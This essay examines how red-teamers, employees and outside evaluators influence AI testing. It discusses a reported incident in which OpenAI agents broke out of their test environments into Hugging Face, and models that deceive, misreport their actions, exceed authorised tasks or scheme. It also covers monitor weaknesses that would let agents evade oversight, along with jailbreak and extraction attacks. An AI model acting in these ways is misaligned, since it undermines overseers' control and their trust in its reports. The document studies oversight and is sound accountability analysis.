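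Other teams had such narrow tasks that objections were unlikely to arise. One interviewee worked on a program that writes comments under social media posts. His team of four divided up a list of forbidden keywords and discussed only those words. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A company can use such a test to check whether it is complying with a rule about words, but many harmful answers would pass because they contain no suspicious word, such as "You should be fine" said to a patient who has taken a double dose.

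An engineer at an e-commerce company said it put shareholders first when deciding how far to comply, because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. It would aim to be "the second least" compliant company in AI safety, rather than the least. She reasoned that the safest company would sacrifice customer experience. If that is the goal, the company does not need to fix a new kind of harm that a tester discovers, at least until a regulator notices it.

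The red-teamers often had little standing to argue. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One tester described outside pressure that was more productive. Her team's early results showed that an app for trying on clothes and make-up did not meet Apple's App Store standards. Overruling the red team would not have got the app into the store, because Apple set the standards.

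The researchers found their interviewees through social networks and then referrals from the first participants. The average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience. Several worked at universities, not companies. The interviews show that some testers face these pressures but can't show how common they are in China, let alone at large American developers. Managers might also give different accounts. One who ordered testers to stop attacking weather sensors, for example, may have been trying to protect the sensors.

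### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a *New York Times* investigation based partly on the emails. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

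The employees had got past every lower stage and still achieved no uptake. One difficulty was that their complaint concerned information the company was failing to collect, so they had no failed test to show the executives. However, Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that before the breach OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

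Better monitoring might have helped. In October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). This was easier than detecting the breach as it happened, because the company already knew what to look for. Somebody would also have had to respond to the alert in July.

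OpenAI staff had complained about security for years. Even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some told leaders and the board that outsiders could easily obtain the company's secrets, partly because anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security, according to five people cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. In August 2026, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. The complaints may have contributed to that decision, but the breach a month earlier is a more obvious cause.

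These cases became public because something went wrong. Reporters have less reason to look for cases where executives accepted a warning and nothing went wrong, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often OpenAI listens to its staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing its secrets and say the stated reasons were a pretext. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date. The fullest account of the background is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

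All three had worked on keeping AI systems open to inspection. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on the *chain of thought*, the working notes a model writes before it answers. With Wang and other co-authors, they argued that developers should preserve the ability to read these notes. By the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI discussion channel that included the company's chief scientist.

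By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. If his account is right, the objection had reached the board by a permitted route, and an outsider knew about it with the company's consent.

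Korbak's dispute was about outside access. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach, and he was the main technical contact. He argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, did not want outside groups to see OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. In July, Wang and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower development so that safety research could catch up. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, she coined the term "pacing" for this idea.

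On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

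They report different explanations. Korbak was told he had breached trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He has also written that the company objected to how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

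On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms and were not The Information's source. Their contacts with outsiders were coordinated with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep safety staff free to talk with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules about such conversations.

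OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and said they would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. They agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to preserving the ability to monitor models. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later described a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

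In the *Journal*'s later investigation, an OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account, so it is unclear what the company objected to in her case. Investigators had told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

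### What remains unproven

Some points favour OpenAI. Disappearing messages can prevent a company from checking what its staff have told outsiders, and a developer has legitimate reasons to protect the design of its models. OpenAI had also tolerated sharp criticism from these employees. The blog thezvi, which largely sides with the researchers, quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so. Firing him for his opinions would have departed from that policy. A company may also have good legal reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case.

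The researchers can point out that OpenAI has published no example of confidential information that any of them shared, and they say they never received a written explanation. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues used them without trouble, the company would need to explain why it treated him differently. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he believed the real reason for his firing was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety above its short-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

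Showing retaliation would require evidence that OpenAI would have kept someone who handled information the same way but had not criticised the company or pressed for outside access. The investigation file might contain that evidence, as might records of other employees who used Signal or kept access they no longer needed. Without it, the timing is suspicious but proves little, since the leak inquiry and the researchers' campaign concerned the same secret designs. Both sides could also be sincere. Balesni said that part of him hoped the explanation was a badly run investigation, combined with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

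Earlier cases at OpenAI are equally contested. The company fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, but he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. It also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. A series of disputed cases may justify an independent inquiry, but each could have a different cause.

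The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right about these three. Staff who don't know which conversation or setting led to a colleague's dismissal may avoid all contact with outside evaluators. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that could confirm it.

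On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. Constantin reports that they set a deadline of 13 November. They also asked chief executive Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

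The researchers' proposals had mixed results. OpenAI signed agreements with outside assessors in November, as the researchers had urged, but Altman had promised such access before the dismissals. The company also said it agreed with them about monitoring, but it will have acted on that agreement only if it gives up or changes a design as a result.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a third-level change because it stopped a release. The reported reason was that, in internal tests, the model deceived more than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Employees and outside critics had been warning about similar behaviour since the summer, but that does not show that their warnings led to the decision.

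However, the published reports mention no objector, so they show only that people acted on the test results. Employees may have argued for weeks about whether the results were bad enough, or everyone may have agreed on the first day. Executives may also have become more cautious because the Hugging Face breach had drawn attention from Congress and the public.

Dissent could still have had an influence earlier, when OpenAI decided to test whether the model stayed within its authorised tasks and how much deception was too much. If a critic had persuaded the company to add that test or tighten that limit, the critic would deserve part of the credit for the shelving. The final scores can't show whether this happened, but minutes of the meetings where OpenAI planned the tests could.

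When the two employees emailed to ask for monitoring that would produce evidence, executives put the schedule first. In September, OpenAI had test results and gave up its schedule. A public disaster occurred between the two decisions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of having test results. The comparison still suggests that a tester who wants to change a release decision should object early, while there is time to test the objection.

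### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has protected some AI employees from retaliation since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the leading American developers. Its whistleblower rules cover their employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests whether a model helps with biological weapons should qualify, but an outside contractor who does the same work probably would not.

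A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a *catastrophic risk*, or that the company has broken the act itself. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does certain things, such as helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, but still far above a single fatal dosing error. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a promise in the framework can also break the law.

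The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation, and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. Employees can therefore raise an objection with senior leadership even if their manager would rather not forward it.

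Most disputes about the choice of tests would not qualify, as these examples show.

| Employee's objection | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's tests leave out patients who write in broken English | Not protected: the danger is real but not catastrophic as the law defines it |
| A political bias test uses slanted questions | Not protected |
| The company skipped a biological weapons test that its published framework promised | Protected as a report of a suspected breach |
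| The company ran the promised test, but the test is too easy | Protected only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that this creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe |
| Any of these, when the employee tells only METR or a journalist | Not protected: neither is among the recipients the law lists |

The last row is relevant to the OpenAI dismissals. SB 53 could protect the researchers' warnings to executives and a board member if they met the law's test of danger, but it would not protect the researchers' conversations with Greenblatt. In a lawsuit, the researchers would first have to show that a protected warning contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons.

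California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who tell a superior or a government agency about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. It does not protect a tester who objects to a lawful test plan only because they think it is foolish.

European Union law gives somewhat more protection to employees who object to the choice of tests. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, so a tester could argue that using an outdated test is a breach. The directive also covers contractors and former workers, and sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when they have reported a breach and the authorities have failed to act in time. It would still not cover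 a disagreement over which harms matter most unless the company's choice broke a legal duty.

### Leaving to criticise from outside

Employees whose objections have no effect can leave and object publicly. Beth Barnes worked on AI alignment at OpenAI before she left in 2022 to start an evaluation project at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The project became the independent organisation METR in 2023. In a 2025 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Barnes made a case against safety-minded people working at the leading AI companies. She thought these companies often behaved reasonably given their immediate circumstances, but that their overall course was reckless.

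If she is right, winning an argument about one test may change little. A manager can truthfully say that the company's tests are as good as its rivals' and that a delay would only let a less careful competitor get ahead. Someone outside the company can question the race itself and compare developers without needing their approval. But people who leave lose their say in daily decisions, and if all the worried employees left, probably nobody inside would notice a badly chosen test. Barnes built an influential organisation after leaving, but most people who resign do not found one.

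Leaving can also be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, said he gave up equity to remain free to criticise the company. Jan Leike, who resigned as co-leader of the team working on controlling highly capable AI, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Both accounts appear in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Press reports about the exit agreements led OpenAI to say it would not enforce their non-disparagement terms, but the company still closed Leike's team and distributed its work among other groups.

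A resignation can reach a much larger audience than an internal memo. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days after reading METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. In resigning, he publicly warned that some AI researchers believed their products might wipe out humanity. Soon afterwards, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI development. The order of events suggests that he had some influence, but the breach and the July letter had already put pressure on both companies.

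Critics who leave a company also depend on the employees who stay. METR could describe what OpenAI's agents had done only because the company let it see internal records, with technical help from Korbak. He now wants AI companies to write clear rules for how their employees may deal with outside auditors.

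## What outside critics and evaluators can change

Most outside critics see far less of a company than METR saw of OpenAI. A chemist can correct a wrong answer in a public benchmark using only the published question. But someone who suspects that a company ignored a bad result has to see its records and talk to its staff, and this greater access usually comes with more conditions.

| Route | Who sets the scope | What outsiders can see | What they can publish | Who must respond |
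|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criticism | The critic | Released questions, answers and reports | Anything lawful | Nobody |
| Testing through a public interface | The tester, within the terms of use | The product's answers | Usually anything, at some risk to their account | Nobody, unless the developer has promised to answer reports |
| Public red-team event | The organisers, often together with developers | Answers from the models on offer | Whatever the organisers and developers agreed | Usually nobody |
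| Invited testing before release | The developer and the evaluator | An unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards off | Whatever the contract allows, often after the developer's review | The developer, which decides what to do |
| Embedded assessment | The developer and the assessor | Some internal code, records and staff | Reports, after redactions | The developer, which decides what to do |

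None of these routes lets an outsider force a developer to change a test or hold back a model. Courts and regulators have more power, but they usually act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported.

### Correcting a published benchmark

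In 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. They wanted questions that the leading models of the time could not answer, so contributors first tried each question on several models. Only questions that the models failed to answer correctly went on to human reviewers.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used an AI agent to compare the answer key with published research, and human experts checked a sample. FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the answers, give or take four percentage points, conflicted directly with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gave oganesson, an element of which physicists have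 made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, and too reactive to count as noble.

FutureHouse blamed how the organisers had collected the questions. Reviewers did not have to check an answer's full explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. The rule that models had to fail each question also lets wrong answers through. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of the answer keys are wrong, and models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. The models will "fail" nearly all of the 50, because the key marks a correct answer as a mistake. Roughly 240 questions then pass the filter, these 50 and the 190 that models answered incorrectly, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% before review begins.

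In response to the audit, the organisers had experts re-examine a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and the experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18%. This figure and the audit's measure slightly different things, since an expert can reject an answer that no paper contradicts, or accept one that a paper does contradict. Even the lower figure affects how scores should be read. If 18% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows all the right answers will score about 82% on those questions, and a higher score would suggest that it has learned the mistakes. The organisers also started a separate version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, which they can keep correcting. FutureHouse had meanwhile released its own set of questions that had passed its checks, which it could do without anyone's consent.

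This was uptake at the first level, the correction of a faulty test. FutureHouse also made a broader complaint that new answer keys don't address, which is that a contest to defeat models rewards obscure and tricky questions that may reveal little about whether a model would be useful to a scientist. The organisers and their critics could settle the dispute over the keys by looking up the research, which gave them what Longino called shared standards, but they had no comparable way to settle what a hard exam ought to measure. Critics probably correct errors more easily than they change priorities, both for this reason and because correcting a key requires little of the organisers. Nobody seems to have counted enough cases to show how large the difference is.

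### Testing a product from outside

Outsiders have occasionally changed what companies measure. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They reported errors by both sex and skin type, which revealed a gap that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. The worst program was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

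In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon misclassified 31% of these women, and Kairos misclassified 23%. The contrast suggests that being named in the first audit made the three companies act. However, Buolamwini and Gebru did not pick those companies at random, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. A company can also improve on a known test without improving as much elsewhere.

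The companies had to measure errors for each group to improve on these figures, which is uptake at the second level. A third-level change is harder to attribute to an audit. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software, although it had disputed the follow-up study. The audit may have contributed to that decision without being enough to cause it alone.

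In both audits, everyone agreed on what counted as an error, and once the researchers had published the error rates, a company with a high one could expect customers to notice. By contrast, a tester who complains that the medicine chatbot is condescending would first have to persuade the company that condescension is a fault.

### Safe harbour and flaw disclosure

Testers without an agreement must also follow the product's terms of use, which often forbid the requests they need to make. An independent tester might pose as a nurse and ask the medicine chatbot for the largest dose a child could survive. A poisoner might type the same question, so the company may close the tester's account.

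In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter saying that fear of bans and lawsuits was discouraging legitimate testing, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. They asked for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith, and a direct way to report flaws. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained that outsiders had an effect only in "gotcha" moments, when they caught a company out in public.

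*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) divides the proposal into two protections. Under a *legal* safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical* one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts, or at least gives them a fair way to appeal. A promise not to sue does little for a researcher who loses their account halfway through a study. Companies have reason to hesitate, because a malicious user could claim to be a researcher. The paper suggests that companies could let independent bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies.

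The law is unlikely to solve this problem for outside evaluators. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for this kind of research, largely because the exemption would not have changed researchers' main difficulty, which was the companies' control over accounts.

Under *coordinated flaw disclosure*, a tester reports a flaw privately, the developer gets a fixed period to repair it, and the tester then publishes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues followed this procedure for *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), after discovering that a simple, odd request could make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. They also warned that blocking one such request does not remove the memorised text from the model.

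This distinction affects how much a report achieves. A developer that blocks one attack has changed its product but not its tests. If it also adds similar attacks to the tests for its next model, the tester has achieved second-level uptake. Outsiders can rarely find out whether a developer has done this.

A flaw in one model often affects others. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues therefore proposed a standard form for flaw reports and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer concerned. For example, if three companies built medicine chatbots on the same model, a tester who found that one chatbot overlooked overdoses would need to send only one report to reach all three companies.

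Developers offer parts of this, mostly for conventional security flaws. In 2024, OpenAI widened its legal safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues. The critics therefore changed at least one company's rules. However, when OpenAI began paying for reports of security bugs in 2023, it excluded complaints about what its models say. Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025 and also excluded harmful answers, which it asked people to report through the feedback button in its products. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for ways around their safeguards against biological weapons, but they chose who could take part. OpenAI also required participants to keep their findings confidential.

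Someone who discovered that the medicine chatbot misses overdoses described in broken English would probably not have qualified for any of these paid programmes. They could have published the finding, but no one would have been obliged to respond.

### Public red-team events

The organisers of a public red-teaming event arrange permission in advance for participants to test the models. The Generative Red Team challenge at DEF CON in August 2023 drew 2,244 people, who held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose among 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a false claim about a citizen's rights. Non-profits had brought more than 200 students, many from community colleges, so not everyone was a regular at hacker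 conferences. Participants still had to spend a weekend in Las Vegas, at their own or somebody else's expense.

The organisers at DEF CON defined the harms in advance, partly from a White House statement of principles for AI. A participant who thought the most serious danger was missing from the 21 tasks could demonstrate it but earned no points for doing so. The experts in Singapore, by contrast, discussed the list of harms before they tested a model.

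The organisers published a report on the results the following year, without revealing which model had given which answer. Anonymity probably made it easier for competing companies to take part, but it also meant that readers could not check whether a particular company had fixed its model, and a company that ignored the findings faced no embarrassment. The event gave many people their first experience of testing AI, but there is little public evidence that it changed any developer's tests.

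Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed practitioners and observed public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They concluded that red-teaming in the public interest has to go beyond attacks on finished systems, and that the public should have more ways to help judge harm. The study is qualitative, and some of the researchers belong to the movement they describe, so it is better evidence of how such events work than of how many flaws they find. Its main criticism fits the DEF CON challenge well, because professionals decided what would count as a successful attack, even though the public supplied thousands of them.

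*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second challenge at DEF CON, in August 2024, in which 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Participants submitted reports to a panel from OLMo's own safety programme, which had to answer them. The panel decided whether to change the model's documentation and paid for reports that showed it needed changing.

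The documentation gave both sides a shared standard because a tester could compare it with what the model did, as FutureHouse had compared the answer key with published papers. If the medicine chatbot's documentation said that it recognises overdoses, a tester could submit 50 messages describing overdoses in broken English and show that it missed 20. The panel would then have to defend the claim or add a warning. But a warning doesn't oblige anyone to delay a release, and the Allen Institute had already released OLMo. The panel's members also came from the programme whose work they were judging. A commercial developer with more to lose might have been less generous.

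### Invited testing before release

Evaluators who test a model before its release could in principle affect the release decision, but the developer invites them and largely determines what they examine. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, or to add evidence about them. An evaluator with that task can usefully show that a claim is wrong, but has no obvious occasion to object that the company makes no claim about, for example, patients who write in broken English.

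Outside evaluators can get considerable access. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited chain of thought (METR, 2026). It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. When METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR stated that this assessment covered only whether the model could speed up AI research, so it is not a general verdict on the model's safety.

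The public may learn of a result only through the developer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. NPR described the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided, with no uniform rules to protect the weaker side.

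Invited testers do get flaws repaired. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. Its team had expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and eventually found that the weaknesses became dangerous when combined with a way of misleading the model. A team with only one of these specialisms could easily have stopped too early. The account comes from OpenAI, which naturally chose a collaboration that had gone well.

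GPT-5.5, released in 2026, is a less encouraging example. The UK's AI Security Institute found a problem with the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute's finding led OpenAI to change the product, but OpenAI released the model even though the institute could not verify the change. The safeguards may still have worked well.

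The clearest known case of an outside evaluator objecting to a release concerns Claude Opus 4. In early 2025, Anthropic gave an early version of the model to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the system card that May. It attributed much of the behaviour to a training problem that it had since largely fixed, and released a later version.

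Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had warned about, but counting this as third-level uptake would require knowing what Anthropic would have done without the warning. Developers routinely replace early versions, and Anthropic was also finding problems in its own tests. It relied mainly on its own evidence that the final model was better. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing advice that many companies would have preferred to keep private.

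### The promise of employee-like access

Tests run just before release come too late to reveal much about how a model behaved during training or how the company used it internally. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators earlier access. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic said its embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

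Neither company had settled the details. A group of evaluators published an open letter on the conditions that would make embedded evaluation credible. They argued, among other things, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, which was already a business partner.

OpenAI published its own conditions ten days after the pledge. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts, wrote that assessors should be able to "challenge our assumptions" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Her document made *safety cases* the first area for assessment. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is managing the risks of an activity adequately, with its assumptions and remaining uncertainties stated. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence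 in a safety case holds up and whether staff had kept to its conditions. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

OpenAI had already tried a form of embedded assessment. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the computers they used never left the building. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

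OpenAI received a 61-page report on this pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not reveal on their own what it had removed. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed a dangerous technical detail or an embarrassing conclusion. METR and Redwood expected more openness in future assessments.

### The November agreements

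On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on press reports, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and descriptions from OpenAI and the assessors that thezvi reproduced.

| Assessor | Question | Extent | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to, and can withhold material on security, commercial or technical grounds |
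| METR | Did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in ways existing tests missed? | One training run, with a second assessment of monitoring under discussion | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour good enough, and do they cover enough? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models and pre-approved staff; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
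| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | Researchers working at OpenAI | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

If Apollo's six people work full time, they will put in about 24 months of labour between them, much more than outsiders had before. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach involved three researchers and six days on site. The researchers had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

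The agreements still fall short of Altman's pledge, because an employee's access does not normally end after six weeks or cover only one training run. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thought these conversations were important because staff can tell outsiders what they have missed. METR had similarly argued in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

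The rules for conversations matter especially to employees who disagree with the company. Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list believes that colleagues skipped a safety check and writes to Apollo. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, so the company would learn that the engineer had written. Few people are likely to try this so soon after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over contacts with outsiders. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to someone who isn't on the list. However, assessors would first have to know whom to ask for.

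If an approved employee told Apollo the same thing, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for instance from training records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but its readers might not learn what the employee had said. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, and reporting a refusal puts some pressure on the company to answer.

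Apollo negotiated better terms for redactions than METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not remove information simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) pointed out that if evidence is removed, other researchers may be unable to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

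### Security and independence

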